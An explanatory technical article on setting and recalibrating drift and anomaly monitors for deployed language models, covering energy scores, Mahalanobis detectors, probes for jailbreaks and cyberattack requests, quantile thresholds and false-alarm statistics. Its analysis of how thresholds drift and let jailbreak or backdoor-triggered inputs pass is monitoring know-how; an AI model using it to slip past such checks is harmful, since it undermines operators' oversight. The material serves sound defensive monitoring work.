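# Recalibrating distribution-shift detectors for deployed language models

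## How a drift monitor compares live traffic with a calibration set

A drift monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model and checks whether the model's current inputs still resemble those from an earlier, trusted period. For a language model, the inputs are prompts. The monitor usually computes a number from the model's outputs or activations (the vectors that each layer of the network produces while processing an input) rather than comparing the text itself. It raises an alarm when that number leaves an expected range, which engineers measure beforehand on a calibration set, a sample of inputs they assume are normal.

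Operators rely on such monitors because checking the model's answers directly is slow and expensive. Banks have long had the same difficulty with credit scorecards, the models that predict which borrowers will default. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank may have to wait twelve months to learn whether a prediction was right, so in the meantime it compares its present customers with those on whom it built the scorecard. The trouble with the substitute is that normal use changes. Users arrive with a new language or much longer documents, and the range from last spring stops describing ordinary traffic, although the model may answer as well as before. Recalibration means measuring the range again on newer data without retraining the model. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for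 correcting a model's stated probabilities, which is a different procedure.)

"Calibration band" is a descriptive label for the expected range, and few papers use it. Papers on single-input detectors use the term "threshold", which is a band bounded on only one side. Quality engineers say "control limits", and statisticians who test for shift refer to a "reference" or "source" distribution.

### One request, from prompt to alarm

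*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safety training. But the monitor is calibrated only on harmless examples, so it detects unusual processing.

Suppose a user sends a prompt to Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers. The model reads the whole prompt before writing anything, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for the last token (a word or piece of a word). The monitor subtracts each layer's vector from the next one to measure how the representation moved at that step. In every dimension, it then subtracts the average movement on the calibration examples and divides by the standard deviation of those movements. A small movement in a dimension that normally varies little can therefore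 count for more than a large movement in one that varies a lot. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. The monitor combines the 32 layer scores into a single number, accounting for the fact that some of them tend to rise and fall together. If that number exceeds the threshold, the system returns a preset fallback message. Otherwise, the model writes its answer.

Min and colleagues set the monitor's threshold at the 90th percentile of scores from 200 clean examples, which should flag 10% of harmless prompts. In their backdoor experiments, where an attacker has planted hidden behaviour during training, the monitor flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the model, and in the jailbreak experiments 13% to 22%. They attribute the excess to sampling variance in so small a set, but variance alone would push the rate below 10% about as often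 as above it, and both reported ranges are entirely above 10%. The excess probably arises partly because the monitor scored the calibration examples against averages and standard deviations computed from those same examples. They held each example out when refitting the last step, which combines the layers, but apparently not in the earlier steps, so calibration examples would look slightly more normal than fresh prompts do.

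### Scores for a single input

The energy score comes from image recognition. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise "out-of-distribution" inputs, the field's term for inputs unlike those a model trained on. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Writing fₖ(x) for the logit of answer k and T for a scaling constant, the temperature, the energy is

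E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T)

The largest logit dominates the sum, so at T = 1 the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. It is low when at least one logit is large and higher when all of them are small. With logits of 10, 6 and 5, the top answer has probability 0.976 and the energy is −10.02. Subtracting 5 from each logit leaves the probability unchanged but raises the energy to −5.02, because the energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

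A language model's possible "answers" are the tens of thousands of tokens it could write next, so the formula gives one energy per position, and an operator has to pool these values. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) lists the same formula among the signals for recognising unfamiliar inputs in large models. But *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses "energy score" for a different measure, a composite built from activations inside a transformer, and reports that it separates familiar from unfamiliar text better than the entropy of the model's output does.

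The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the average, in units of normal variation. With h(x) for the activation vector, μ for its mean over normal data and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and which ones vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

If two independent dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, an input 5 units from the mean along the first is at a distance of 0.5 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. An input only half a unit from the mean along the second is at a distance of 5. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted one mean per class of image, with a shared covariance, and scored each image by its distance to the nearest class. In one of their comparisons, at a setting that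 accepted 95% of familiar images, the score detected 90.9% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

Recent detectors for language models use the same formula but apply it to different inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the mean and covariance in every layer from a set of trusted examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) works on a guardrail, a separate model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. It averages the token vectors in the guardrail's second-to-last layer and measures the distance from that average to the nearer of the safe and unsafe means.

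A linear probe works differently, because it learns from labelled examples of the thing to catch. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With xⱼ for the activation at token j, n for the number of tokens and w for a vector of learned weights, the simplest version has the score

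s = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

The system adds a constant to the score s, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and acts when that value exceeds a threshold. The score measures resemblance to a known kind of harm, whereas energy and Mahalanobis distance measure unfamiliarity. It still changes when ordinary traffic does, for example when prompts get longer. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 200 tokens but 0.01 in one of 20,000. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones, and they replaced the plain average with designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text.

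### Setting the band, and what it costs

All of these scores need a cut-off. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors, write the usual rule compactly. The operator picks a budget α, the share of harmless inputs it can afford to flag, and sets

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) over all x in the calibration set

With 200 calibration prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th score in ascending order, and ten prompts score above it. At a target of 1%, only two prompts score above the threshold, so a strict threshold is estimated from very little data.

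An invented example shows how a threshold becomes outdated. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, so a threshold of 58.2 flags 5% of them. Months later, users ask more technical questions, and the mean for harmless traffic rises to 53 with the same spread. The old threshold now flags 14.8% of harmless prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% would now flag 4.2%, which is a larger multiple because the same shift has a greater proportional effect farther into the tail.

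Recalibrating on the new traffic raises the threshold to 61.2, which returns the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) to 5% but also lets more attacks through. If attack prompts score 65 on average, again with a standard deviation of 5, the detection rate (the share of bad inputs flagged) falls from 91% to 77%. These two rates together make up the monitor's operating point, and moving the threshold changes both.

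Papers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it involves no threshold. In the example, the AUROC after the drift is 0.955, but with a 1% budget the same monitor catches only 53% of attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 for one detector on the model Llama-2, against a family of attacks that append a machine-generated suffix. The detector caught 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the threshold in use may still perform poorly.

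"False positive" can also have the opposite meaning in older papers. Liu and colleagues count familiar inputs as "positive", so their false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses. Energy scoring cut that rate from 51% to 33% on average in one set of tests. Tehabsim and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a harmless input that a detector flags.

### Scores for a window of traffic

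A single-input monitor tests each request as it arrives. A window monitor collects a group of requests, such as the last thousand, and compares their distribution with that of the calibration sample. The two can disagree when every score in the window falls within the range that the single-input monitor accepts, but the scores as a group have shifted towards the top of that range. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that their window tests, in turn, cannot decide whether any particular input is out of distribution.

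One of the tests they compared is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which handles one number at a time. For each value z, let F(z) be the share of calibration scores at or below z and G(z) the share in the live window. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

The test converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level such as 0.05. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and running a separate test on each makes a false alarm more likely. Rabanser and colleagues divide the level by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 4,096 dimensions, the corrected level is about 0.000012. A modest shift is unlikely to produce a p-value that low, so they first compress the data to a few dimensions. In their image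 experiments, using the output of a trained classifier as the compressed data worked best.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole vectors at once. It needs a similarity function (a kernel) that equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the calibration sample) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

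If both samples come from one distribution, the three averages nearly cancel. To get a p-value, the monitor shuffles the inputs between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples give a result at least as large. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 live samples.

Credit-risk teams mostly use the population stability index. They sort values into bins and compare the share of the original sample in each bin, qⱼ, with the present share, Pⱼ:

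PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

Suppose a monitor divides the calibration energies into four bins of 25% each, and live traffic now falls into those bins at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The population stability index is then 0.23, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is at least 0.20. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed substantially, so 0.23 would warrant a closer look.

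du Pisanie and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to justify statistically, but that p-values have their own defect when samples are large. With 1,000 inputs on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reaches the 5% level at a gap of about 0.06. With 100,000 on each side, a gap of 0.006 is enough. A busy language-model service can fill a window of that size quickly, and no two days of real traffic match so closely. A significant p-value there shows that a difference exists and says little about its size.

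### What may have changed

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same. For example, a support assistant launches in Kenya and begins to receive its usual questions in Swahili. Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. During a phishing campaign, for instance, phishing might rise from 2% to 10% of the messages an e-mail classifier receives, with each phishing message much like earlier ones. Under concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the question "Can I return this after three weeks?" needs a different reply.

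Real changes mix these types. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations change its symptoms. A statistic can also move when users have not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries. When a new lender enters the market and screens everyone for marketing purposes, every customer looks riskier. Similarly, editing the hidden instructions that precede each conversation with a language model can shift the activations for every request.

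Degradation is a separate category because it describes the model's performance, such as a rise in its error rate from 4% to 9%. Input drift alone cannot show whether a model is failing. If the assistant keeps giving the old answer to the refund question, its error rate rises while the distribution of its inputs stays the same, so a monitor of inputs or activations detects nothing. The Swahili launch changes every statistic but may not worsen performance.

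### Three events that go by the name of false alarm

Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because the term "false alarm" covers three different events. One is the no-change alarm, which a drift test raises when the distribution has not moved. Its frequency depends on the test's significance level and how often the operator runs the test. A test at the 5% level, run every hour on fresh data, will produce about 1.2 such alarms a day in stable traffic.

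A benign-shift alarm follows a real change that did the model no harm. Whether it counts as false depends on the hypothesis under test. Rabanser and colleagues test whether the two distributions are equal, so an alarm after the Swahili launch is correct. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model's risk, meaning its expected loss, has risen by no more than a tolerance the operator chose in advance, so the same alarm is an error if the assistant handles Swahili well. More data reduces false alarms that occur when nothing has changed, relative to real detections, but it makes benign-shift alarms more frequent because a larger window makes smaller harmless changes detectable.

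The third event is a false positive on an individual request, where the monitor flags a harmless input. With a 1% false-positive rate and a million harmless prompts a day, a monitor working as designed still wrongly flags about 10,000 prompts daily.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the Swahili case in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They combined a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, with a Mahalanobis detector, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless conversations like those in training. Then they machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. The flags correctly identified unfamiliar input, since Swahili was new to the detector, but nearly all of them were wrong as judgments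 about safety.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the detector's mean and covariance lowered the rate to 7.6%, and the average share of misaligned conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. This changed how the detector scores conversations. Recalibration in the narrow sense would have kept the scores the same and raised the threshold until most Swahili conversations passed, but any misaligned conversation that scored no higher than those would have passed too.

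## Theory: why a change in inputs does not show that a model is failing

If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, a model's risk, or average loss, is its error rate. Suppose an operator sorts traffic into topics, and write p(x) for topic x's share of the traffic and r(x) for the model's error rate on that topic. Then

R = Σₓ p(x) · r(x)

Under covariate shift, the shares change from p to q but the correct answers do not. An unchanged model therefore keeps its error rate on each topic, as long as the questions within a topic stay equally hard. The risk changes by

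ΔR = Σₓ [q(x) − p(x)] · r(x)

The differences in brackets add up to zero because any share of traffic that one topic gains is lost by others. If the model's error rate is the same on every topic, the whole sum is also zero, however much the traffic shifts. Risk rises only when traffic shifts, on balance, toward topics with higher error rates.

Take an assistant whose traffic moves from 90% billing and 10% technical questions to 60% and 40%.

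| Error on billing | Error on technical | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% | 18.5% | 14% |

A monitor that reads only the inputs receives the same data in all three cases. The population stability index is 0.54 each time, more than twice the level that credit-risk teams treat as a substantial change. Energy scores might differ between the cases, since they come from the model's outputs and a model may be less confident on topics it gets wrong. But this depends on the model, and an operator needs labelled answers to check it.

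The size of a covariate shift limits how much it can change total error. With two topics, the change equals the growth in one topic's share multiplied by the gap between the two topics' error rates, here 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. That gap cannot exceed 100 points, so this shift could raise or lower total error by at most 30 points. But the limit applies to the full distribution of inputs, and a monitor tracks only a summary of it, which can stay the same while the inputs change.

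### When the correct answers change

Concept drift is the reverse case. The shares stay at p, and the error rates change:

ΔR = Σₓ p(x) · [r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% error rate on both topics, and a software update then makes 40% of its technical answers wrong. Its overall error rate rises from 5% to 8.5%. As with the shortened refund period, the same questions still produce the same activations and logits, so the monitor raises alarms no more often than before.

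Monitoring activations instead of text does not remove the need for labels. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a frozen model computes its activations from the input, so they contain no information about the correct answer that the full input lacks, though they may make that information much easier for a small probe to extract. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise concludes that detecting pure concept drift requires labelled responses. In practice, a software update often changes the traffic because users complain or mention the new version. A monitor may then raise an alarm, but it is detecting the users' reaction rather than the model's errors.

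Real shifts usually combine the two effects. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds the model finds hard, or people with the same characteristics might have different chances of employment. To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues construct a shared mix S, which gives the most weight to inputs common in both places. It is needed because nobody can compare error rates on inputs that occur in only one of them. The change in risk is then

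ΔR = (R_old on S − R_old on p) + (R_new on S − R_old on S) + (R_new on q − R_new on S)

where "R_old on S" means the old error rates averaged over the shared mix. The middle term isolates the changed answers, and the outer two come from the changed mix.

Suppose the assistant's traffic moves from 90% billing and 10% technical questions to 60% and 40%, while its error on billing rises from 5% to 8% and its error on technical questions stays at 20%. Total error rises from 6.5% to 12.8%. The weights that Cai and colleagues use give a shared mix of 82% billing and 18% technical. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix adds 1.2 points, the higher billing error adds 2.5, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 2.6. The change in mix therefore accounts for about 3.8 of the 6.3 points. An input monitor responds only to the change in mix, and it would respond the same way if that change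 had not raised the error. The calculation needs labelled examples from both periods.

### Alarms for harm instead of alarms for change

Much of the literature on drift classifies shifts by type, such as covariate shift or label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should instead distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. One reason they give is that the types rest on assumptions that an operator cannot verify and that real data often violate. They also argue that knowing the type would not settle whether to intervene.

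One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations supports the second point. Inputs are points on a plane, in two overlapping round clouds, one per class, with centres one unit either side of the origin. The classifier is the best possible one when 25% of points belong to class 1. If that share rises to 75%, error rises from 12.7% to 26.0%, according to their formula. If it falls to 10%, error drops to 8.7%. With the centres two units from the origin, so that the clouds barely overlap, the rise to 75% increases error only from 1.9% to 3.5%. All three are pure label shifts, but only the first is harmful under the tolerance of five percentage points used in the simulation.

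They also construct a harmful covariate shift. Points near the origin belong to one class and points on a ring around it belong to the other. The training data include only the right-hand third of the ring, so a straight line separates the classes well. After the shift, points appear all the way around the ring. The rule linking position to class has not changed, but the line now puts most of the ring's new points in the wrong class.

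A drift test can fail to distinguish harmful drift from benign drift even when it uses true labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that the data in a stream are no longer independent draws from one distribution. They used a score that fell when the model ranked the correct label low. Slow benign drift and slow harmful drift still produced similar results, because the test measures change and has no benchmark for acceptable loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's definition of harm, which is risk that exceeds its nominal level by too much.

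When the loss is a plain average, the definition can miss serious failures in one topic. After the software update, the assistant's total error had risen by 3.5 points, which would be benign under a five-point tolerance, although 40% of its technical answers were wrong. An operator can give serious errors more weight or test each topic separately, but each additional test requires its own labels. Drift alarms are poor evidence that the model has got worse, but they work without labels, so they are a reasonable prompt for collecting them.

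### What would let a monitor infer harm

Without labels for the new data, an operator can estimate a model's accuracy on it only by assuming something about how the data changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this for an arbitrary classifier in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs perfectly could work out the new accuracy only if the assumptions left a single possible relation between inputs and labels in the new data.

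A small example, modelled on one of theirs, shows why the type of shift matters. A filter sorts messages that users have reported as suspicious, and it marks every message with a link as phishing. Half of the messages are phishing. Links appear in 90% of the phishing messages and 30% of the harmless ones, so 60% of all messages have a link and the filter is wrong 20% of the time. Later, 84% of messages have a link. If this is label shift, phishing must have risen to 90% of messages, and the filter's error has fallen to 12%. If it is covariate shift, a message with a link is as likely to be phishing as before, and the error has risen to 23%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can show whether the filter got better or worse.

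With covariate shift as the assumption, an operator can reuse old labels. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out the standard identity:

R_new = average over old data of [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x)

Each old example counts more if its kind of input has become more common. In the case with 5% and 20% errors, billing examples get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and technical ones 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the weighted error is the correct 11%. The method fails when new traffic contains inputs that the old data lack, because the weight then requires dividing by zero. For example, an assistant that had never received a question in Swahili has no old Swahili answers to reweight. Because almost every prompt to a language model is unique, an operator has to weight topics or other groups instead of individual prompts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes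 this use of groups and notes that label-free estimates commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

Other assumptions also allow an operator to estimate accuracy on new data. Under label shift, the operator reweights by class. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to shift together, and shows that, under a further technical condition, the features that shifted can be identified from the data. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the model's known accuracy, then use the share of new examples above it as the estimate of new accuracy. This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on their image and language datasets, but they prove that it must fail for some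 shifts.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model errs, and monitor how often it predicts a large error. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that inputs wrongly predicted to have large errors do not become more common in deployment, though they do not claim that this always holds exactly. The guarantee does not cover missed harm. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the second model's predictions also stay the same, so the method does not detect the harm.

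Labels from current traffic make most of this unnecessary. If the assistant's error rate has risen to 11%, checking 500 randomly chosen answers would estimate the rate to within about 2.7 points at 95% confidence, which is enough to rule out the old rate of 6.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use such labels in a test that an operator can check continuously.

### Why a threshold loses its guarantee

A change in harmless traffic also affects the monitor's false-positive rate, whatever it does to the model, because the guarantee behind a quantile threshold depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. If 200 calibration scores and the score of a new harmless prompt are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of 201 places in the combined ranking. For a 5% threshold set at the 190th calibration score, 11 of those places are above the threshold,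 so the chance of a false positive is 11/201, or 5.5%. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use this argument for a monitor of models that classify tabular data. Their bound is α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the target rate and K is the number of calibration scores. The argument does not assume a normal distribution and applies in any number of dimensions.

The guarantee requires the operator to fix the scoring procedure beforehand and apply it identically to calibration and live data. Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting partly by looking at data they knew had shifted, and they say the guarantee does not cover that procedure. The layerwise monitor of Min and colleagues scored calibration examples against averages computed from those same examples, which appears to violate this requirement too.

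Once harmless traffic changes, a new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank, so the proof no longer gives a limit on the false-positive rate. That rate depends only on harmless traffic, so it stays the same if attacks grow from 1% to 5% of prompts and the other prompts don't change.

When the scores follow a bell curve, the effect of a change in harmless traffic is easy to calculate. Let d be the shift in standard deviations and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve below z. A threshold set for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean, and after the shift

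false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − d)

The table also includes attacks whose scores have the same spread as those of harmless prompts but average three standard deviations higher. All scores are assumed to move by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores (standard deviations) | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
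| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |

The AUROC is constant because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. At a million harmless prompts a day, a shift of half a standard deviation would produce about 34,000 false positives, and a full one about 92,000. Moving the threshold by the same distance would exactly restore the 1% false positive rate and the 75% detection rate. This is the best case for recalibration, and it requires attack scores to have shifted by the same amount as harmless ones.

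A downward shift is easier to miss because alarms become rarer, which an operator could mistake for an improvement. Meanwhile, the monitor's detection rate drops from 75% to 57%.

### How much data a certified threshold needs

The 5.5% above is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Any one set can produce a threshold that is too low. An operator may want a stronger guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the threshold in use flags at most a share α of harmless inputs.

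The most cautious choice available from m calibration scores is the highest of them. Even that threshold is too low if none of the m scores came from the top α of the harmless distribution. For independent scores the probability of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. Writing δ for the acceptable chance of failure, the operator needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

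m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao calculates that, at 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of 10% requires at least 29 independent harmless units, and a rate of 5% requires 59. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer units, no finite threshold meets the target rate at that confidence, and Gao's rule is to raise no alarms.

These minimum set sizes require a threshold at the highest calibration score, where it may catch few attacks. Larger sets allow a lower threshold, though not as low as the ordinary quantile. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the usual threshold at the 190th score has a 58% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5%. An operator who wants 95% confidence of meeting the target has to use the fifth-highest score instead. For a 1% target, 200 prompts are too few, since even the highest score has a 13% chance of being too low.

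Gao stresses that this stronger guarantee requires the units to be independent, not just exchangeable. Fifty-nine copies of one prompt are exchangeable, but they contain only as much information as a single example. Counting 59 messages from three long conversations as 59 units causes a similar problem. The unit also has to match the one for which the operator limits false alarms. If a monitor runs ten independent checks during a harmless task, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

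More calibration data from last spring makes the estimate of last spring's threshold more precise, but does not make that threshold fit current traffic. To restore the 1% guarantee, an operator needs at least 299 independent harmless units from the new traffic. Someone also has to confirm that these units are harmless, because undetected attacks in the sample would tend to push the new threshold up.

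## Simulations: how often drift detectors raise false alarms

In a simulation, the researcher decides whether and when the data change, and so can easily count false alarms. Nobody has a record of these changes for live traffic. Most of the experiments use tabular data or small images instead of prompts, but an operator could run the same detectors on a language model's energy scores or activations.

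In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors for a simulated 30 days on Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 columns such as age. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Three of the detectors were the population stability index, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and maximum mean discrepancy. The fourth, least-squares density difference, directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The fifth, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell current rows from reference rows and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.6.

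With 50 rows a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. Averaged over five runs, it raised an alarm on 29 days with 100 rows, about 12 days with 150, and 1.6 days with 200. With 300 or more rows, it raised none.

The cause is a fixed threshold, here 0.2, on a statistic that grows as samples shrink. When a live share P is close to the reference share q, ln(P/q) is roughly (P − q)/q, so the index is roughly the sum of (P − q)²/q over the bins. A share estimated from n rows has variance q(1 − q)/n, so each bin contributes (1 − q)/n on average. With B bins and a large reference sample, an unchanged population gives

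average PSI ≈ (B − 1)/n

Singh used ten bins, which makes the average 0.18 for 50 rows and 0.045 for 200. At 50 rows, noise alone pushes about a third of columns over the threshold. The formula underestimates false alarms for larger batches: if a single column is enough to raise the alarm, it predicts about 7 alarm days at 100 rows, but there were 29. Rare values probably explain the difference, since a nearly empty bin makes the logarithm very large. The limit of 200 rows is therefore specific to this dataset, threshold and number of bins. By the same formula, 20 bins would need about twice as many rows.

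Singh also shifted the age column gradually over ten days, by up to 20 years. The table gives results for batches of 200. Detection is the share of those ten days on which the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30 | Detection, 10-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 1.6 | 66% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.2 | 68% | 90% |
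| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 48% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

Maximum mean discrepancy has the best false-alarm figure but is useless here because it never detected the shift. Singh attributes this failure to the default kernel settings, which may miss a change confined to one column.

### A band measured at the wrong sample size

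An operator can make a similar mistake with sample size when measuring a band from data. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulate a monitor for AI agents in banks. The monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into a vector of 128 numbers. For the most critical agents, it compares the average of 500 vectors from a calibration set with the average of the latest 100 live vectors. The statistic is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so it is 0 when they point the same way.

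To set the threshold, the operator has to know how large this statistic gets when nothing has changed. One shortcut is to split the 500 calibration vectors at random into halves of 250, compare the halves, repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile. But the variance of an average of n vectors is proportional to 1/n, and the variances of two independent averages add up when one compares them:

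half-split: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

production: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

For small angles, one minus the cosine is proportional to the squared distance between the averages, so an unchanged agent scores about 1.5 times as high in production as in the half-split comparison. In one dimension, this mismatch would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to only about 11%. In 128 dimensions the rate rises much more, because the statistic sums many small random differences and so varies little around its mean. If the noise is equal in all directions, the half-split threshold is only about 1.2 times the half-split mean, and about 94% of unchanged windows exceed it. Narayanan and Nagaraj report roughly 90%.

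With a small calibration set, the threshold comes out too high instead of too low. Less critical agents have 50 calibration vectors, so the half-split noise is 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08, while production noise is 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.03. The half-split threshold was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, and the monitor raised only a minor warning for one agent with injected drift. For a calibration set of N and a live window of M, the half-split noise is 4/N and the production noise is 1/N + 1/M, so the two are equal only when M is a third of N.

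Narayanan and Nagaraj's repair, the matched bootstrap, reproduces the production comparison:

1. Draw 500 vectors from the calibration set with replacement, so that some may appear more than once, and average them.
2. Independently draw 100 vectors in the same way and average those.
3. Compute the statistic between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile as the threshold.

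With thresholds set this way, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation scored below their thresholds, mostly at 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold. The seven agents with injected drift scored 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. The evidence for the repair is mainly the arithmetic, because the simulation is small and uses artificial vectors, one random seed and a large injected drift. At the target false-alarm rates, which differed between agents, ten unchanged agents should produce about 0.6 false alarms in total, so seeing none does not confirm that the thresholds achieve those rates.

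### Repeated checks

A correct threshold controls the false-alarm rate of one check. If a monitor runs k independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate α, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks at 5% each is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The result is the same whether the checks are 20 days of one statistic or 20 statistics on one day. A monitor that tests 14 independent columns at 5% each would raise a false alarm on about half of all days without a shift.

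Real checks are often correlated. If a monitor recomputes its statistic every hour over the last 24 hours of traffic, successive windows share most of their prompts. It then raises fewer separate false alarms than the formula predicts, but each one tends to last for several checks. The chance of at least one false alarm still cannot exceed k times α, so the Bonferroni correction is safe however the checks depend on each other. With 20 checks, testing each at 0.25% (5% divided by 20) holds the overall rate just under 5%.

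The correction makes real shifts harder to detect. Suppose a shift moves a bell-shaped statistic by three standard errors. A two-sided test at 5% detects it 85% of the time, but after a correction for 14 columns it does so 53% of the time. Singh's tables do not support his claim of the same trade-off, with a substantial reduction in false alarms. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and he gives detection rates only for the uncorrected tests. The counts are also too low for uncorrected tests. A single 5% test should raise an alarm on 1.5 days in 30, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.2. Both versions may have used the stricter threshold.

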